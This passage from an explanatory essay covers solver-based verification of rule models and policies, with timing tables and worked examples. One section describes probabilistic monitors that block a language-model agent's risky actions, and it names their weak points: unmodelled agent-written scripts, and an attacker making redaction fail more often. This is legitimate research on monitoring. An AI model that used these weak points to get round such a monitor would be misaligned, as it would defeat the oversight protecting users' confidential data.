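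The usual alternative to a solver is a heuristic such as Anchors, which estimates an explanation by varying the input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe an invented bank that refuses one applicant and accepts another, and tells both that the reason is an age of 30 to 45 and an income of 50,000 to 70,000. They say researchers have observed such conflicts at rates of up to 99.7% for some combinations of dataset and model. An abductive explanation can't produce this conflict, because everyone who matches it gets the same answer.

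### How long the solver takes

Solvers handle single explanations of ordinary rule models quickly. *No silver bullet* reports that checking one tree or list explanation for redundancy took at most a small fraction of a second on a laptop, and no check reached the limits of half an hour and 4 GB of memory. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that, for decision lists of the kind people use in practice, a solver could usually list every explanation of a prediction.

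This speed is why Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see good reason to use rule models, and in *No silver bullet* they call the approach "ready for widespread practical deployment". The evidence for speed is good, but it comes from researchers who build these tools, and their optimised trees were only six or eight questions deep.

An audit of a whole model takes longer, since it involves thousands of questions. Siala and colleagues gave each model one hour for a complete search for overlapping rules, redundant rules and redundant literals, again on a laptop-class processor:

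| Learner | Models | Ran out of time | Average time to find all overlaps | Average time to find all redundant literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 196 | 21 | – | 94 seconds |
| scikit-learn, trees that predict numbers | 28 | 8 | – | 879 seconds |
| Interpretable AI, classification trees | 177 | 0 | – | 19 seconds |
| Interpretable AI, trees that predict numbers | 28 | 0 | – | 333 seconds |
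| Orange, rule sets | 127 | 12 | 76 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Boomer, rule sets | 180 | 16 | Under a second | 21 seconds |

The averages leave out the models that ran out of time, so they are too favourable. Even so, the solver took only a little over a minute to check the opposing pairs in an average Orange model, a task that would take a person about 21 hours.

The uneven solving times are more worrying for an auditor. The solver either finished a Boomer model in seconds or, for four of the datasets, was still running after an hour. Nobody can tell from the number of rules alone whether a model will finish in time. The scikit-learn regression trees had only 70 rules on average, yet more than a quarter of them timed out.

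Checking pairs also becomes slow as models grow. A rule set with 50,000 rules for each of two answers has 2.5 billion opposing pairs. At a hundredth of a second per pair, roughly the Orange rate, checking them all would take one processor more than nine months. An auditor with a model of that size should use the solver to answer one specific safety question rather than to look for every flaw.

### Verifying policies that nobody reads in full

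A policy acts again and again, so checking its decisions one at a time isn't enough. The auditor also needs a world model to work out what each decision leads to. One standard approach has the solver look for a single step from safety into danger:

$$\text{safe}(s) \;\wedge\; s' \in \text{next}(s, \text{policy}(s)) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{safe}(s')$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is any state that the world model allows next. If no pair of states satisfies this formula, a system that starts safe stays safe for as long as it runs. In the water tank example, "safe" means a level of at most 100 cm, and the solver would confirm the result of the two-case argument.

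The solver may also find a step that could never occur. Suppose the tank's controller had a stray rule that opened the inlet at 99 cm. The level could then go from 99 to 102 cm, so the check would fail. But a tank that starts below 98 cm never reaches 99, because the inlet closes at 95 and the level rises by at most 3 cm a minute. The engineers can prove this by checking the stronger condition "below 98 cm" instead. Finding a condition that is strong enough usually takes some insight into the system.

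Decision trees suit this method because each leaf covers a simple region of states and gives one action. Osbert Bastani and co-authors used this in VIPER (2018), which trains a tree to imitate a neural network's policy so that a solver can verify the tree. The multi-agent trees described earlier, with up to about 4,201 leaves per agent, are a recent successor. Nobody would read that many leaves with care, but a solver can check them one after another. Checking combinations of leaves across agents is harder, because two trees of that size have 17.6 million pairs of leaves, and each further agent multiplies the number by 4,201. A solver can often rule out many combinations at once, but this is not guaranteed.

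The proof covers the tree, not the network it imitates. The 100-leaf tree for the power grid chose the same action as its network in 78.3% of test situations. The operator would therefore have to control the grid with the tree instead of the network to benefit from a proof about the tree, and accept any loss in performance.

### Checking an AI agent's actions as it works

Proving a property of a policy in advance requires a manageable formula for the policy, which a language-model agent doesn't have. Solko-Breslin and colleagues study monitors, described earlier, that instead check each of the agent's actions. The monitors use a probabilistic program written in Datalog, a simple relative of Prolog.

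In one example, an agent removes confidential data from file A with a redaction tool, adds the contents of file B and sends the result to an outside company. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```
0.9 :: sensitive(a).
0.2 :: sensitive(b).
0.1 :: redaction_fails.
sensitive(redacted_a) :- sensitive(a), redaction_fails.
sensitive(result)     :- sensitive(redacted_a).
sensitive(result)     :- sensitive(b).
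```

If the three facts are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the result is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only when file A is sensitive, and file B might be sensitive only when the tool works. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A company that blocks every action with a risk of 30% or more would release the file under the first calculation and block it under the second.

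Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their method on recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. At every risk limit they tried, it blocked all the actions that the exact worst-case calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for an earlier system, Praline. On a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, the new method was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

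Sampling that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the dangerous actions on the first benchmark. Much of that gap arose because the sampler drew each probability from within its estimated range. When the researchers made it use the top of the range, it caught 83% to 96%. Assuming independence can also make the sampler too cautious. When the researchers specified that the files tended to be sensitive together, only 61% of its blocks were justified at the strictest limit.

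These scores show that the approximation agrees with the exact calculation, not that the monitor stops real leaks. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, and they excluded any session with more than 12 facts and rules in total because the exact calculation was infeasible. They also name two serious limits. The first is that in long sessions the worst-case risk can rise to 100% even if every individual risk is tiny, and the monitor would then block everything. The second is that someone has to define in advance what each tool does to sensitive data. That is easy for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model beforehand.

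### What people still have to check

The cutting machine may still hurt someone even if a proof about it is correct. The engineers proved that the repaired list never runs the machine when a hand is detected and the guard is open. They presumably mentioned the guard because they assumed a shut guard keeps hands out. But if the guard closes behind an operator's hand, R1 fires and the blade keeps turning. The proof doesn't cover this case because the property applies only when the guard is open. If the engineers had asked the solver whether the machine can run with any hand detected, it would have found this case at once.

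So the following things remain for people to read, test or trust:

- The property. It has to rule out the harm itself, and not just the way the engineers expected the harm to happen.
- The permitted inputs. If someone adds the condition that a hand is never present while the guard is open, the solver will find no danger even in the unrepaired list, because no dangerous input is left. Running the solver on the property's circumstances alone, without the forbidden output, will expose this. If the solver finds no such input, the proof is empty.
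- The encoding. A program that translates "over 50" as "50 or over" produces a formula for a slightly different model. Marques-Silva cites work showing that publicly available explanation tools can contain bugs. Comparing the formula's outputs with the model's on many random inputs will catch the grosser errors.
- The meaning of the predicates. The proof is about the sensor's signal, so it holds just as well if the sensor can't see a gloved hand.
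- The world model and any probabilities, if the argument uses them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, for instance, assume that an attacker can't make the redaction tool fail more often, and they leave testing that assumption to others.
- The solver. When it finds a dangerous input, anyone can run the model on that input and see. When it reports that none exists, the auditor should ask for a *proof certificate*, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

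People soon discover a false alarm in a solver's report, because the model behaves properly on the supposed counterexample. They are less likely to notice an error that hides a real danger, because the report gives the result they hoped for and no reason to check again.

All of this is much less to read than the model. The property for the cutting machine is one line long, and would still be one line if the list had ten thousand rules. But a short property isn't always adequate. A specification for something like "don't mislead the user" might need a vocabulary as large as the model's.

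### The same questions for a neural network

A neural network is also a mathematical object, and an auditor can write it as a formula too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a very small example with two yes-or-no inputs. The network adds the inputs, subtracts 0.5 and returns 1 if the result is positive. As conditions for a solver, this is

$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 = t - s, \qquad t \geq 0,\; s \geq 0,\; \text{and at least one of } t, s \text{ is } 0$$

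with an output of 1 exactly when $t > 0$. Take the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, for which the output is 1. To test whether $x_1 = 1$ is enough to guarantee that answer, fix it and require the output to be 0. Then $t = 0$, so $x_2 = -0.5 - s$, which is negative. But $x_2$ is either 0 or 1, so this is impossible, and $x_1 = 1$ explains the answer. The decision list "if x1 then 1, else if x2 then 1, else 0" computes the same function and has the same explanation.

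The two models are equally easy to query at this size, but not as they grow. Every unit in such a network is either active ($s = 0$) or inactive ($t = 0$), and the solver may have to consider both. A network with 300 units therefore has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, while a tree with 300 leaves has 300 paths.

In 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev sorted model families by how well programs could explain them in practice. Random forests and boosted trees, like decision lists, were hard in theory but manageable. Neural networks were not manageable, and complex ones still aren't. Researchers have turned to a weaker kind of explanation for them, which guarantees the answer only for inputs within some distance of the one being explained. For a network that controls the cutting machine, such a guarantee might cover small errors in the sensor readings, but it wouldn't establish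 that the machine never runs with a hand near the blade.

Rule models therefore have a real advantage, but it comes more from how well solvers can analyze them than from how easily people can read them. Random forests and boosted trees, which few people call readable, share much of this advantage, and the 2026 survey describes compact encodings for both. An auditor who relies on a solver has less reason to insist on a short rule list and more reason to ask which kinds of model solvers handle well. Even a model built from logic may be too hard to analyze. A logic-gate network with 520,000 gates translates directly into a formula, but a solver may struggle with it just as it would with a neural network.

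The comparison also assumes that the two models are about equally accurate. This is often true for ordinary tabular data, where the rule model then offers stronger guarantees with little loss of accuracy. For images or language, no existing rule model has similar accuracy, so a solver's ability to verify one doesn't help.

### Language models as assistant readers

Solvers can't judge whether a rule is true or a property is sensible, but language models might help. A language model can go through ten thousand rules without fatigue, draw on some medical and engineering knowledge, and translate between English and logic. How far an auditor can rely on its output depends on whether someone can check it.

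A suspected fault is easy to check. If a language model flags a rule set for discharging patients with both pneumonia and asthma, the auditor can use the solver to look for such a patient and ask a doctor whether the discharge is wrong. A false suspicion wastes a few minutes. But confirming that a rule set contains *no* false rules would mean reading the rules again.

There is little direct evidence on how well language models find faults in rule models, but results from the related tasks described earlier suggest caution. The formal models of simple games that Djaffal and colleagues tested were almost always well formed but usually differed from the researchers' own version. An auditor who has a language model write the safety property in logic can expect the same kind of error, a valid formula that means something slightly different from what was intended. In the circuit trial by Ai and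 colleagues, older language models gave high scores to some wrong explanations.

A solver can reduce the risk of mistranslating a requirement into logic. Suppose the requirement is "the machine must not run when a hand is in danger", and a language model offers two versions in logic, only one of which mentions whether the guard is open. The solver can find a case where they disagree, such as a hand detected behind a shut guard. A safety engineer then only has to decide whether the machine should stop in that case, which is much easier than comparing two formulas. This method misses any error that both versions share.

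The planted-fault test described earlier is as suitable for a language model as for a doctor, and much cheaper to repeat. The faults should be new, in case the model has seen published ones in training. Whoever runs the test should also not treat repeated readings as independent. If a language model finds 90% of planted faults in one reading, two readings would find 99% if the misses were unrelated. If it overlooks the same faults every time, the second reading adds nothing, and the same may be true of a second language model trained on much the same text.
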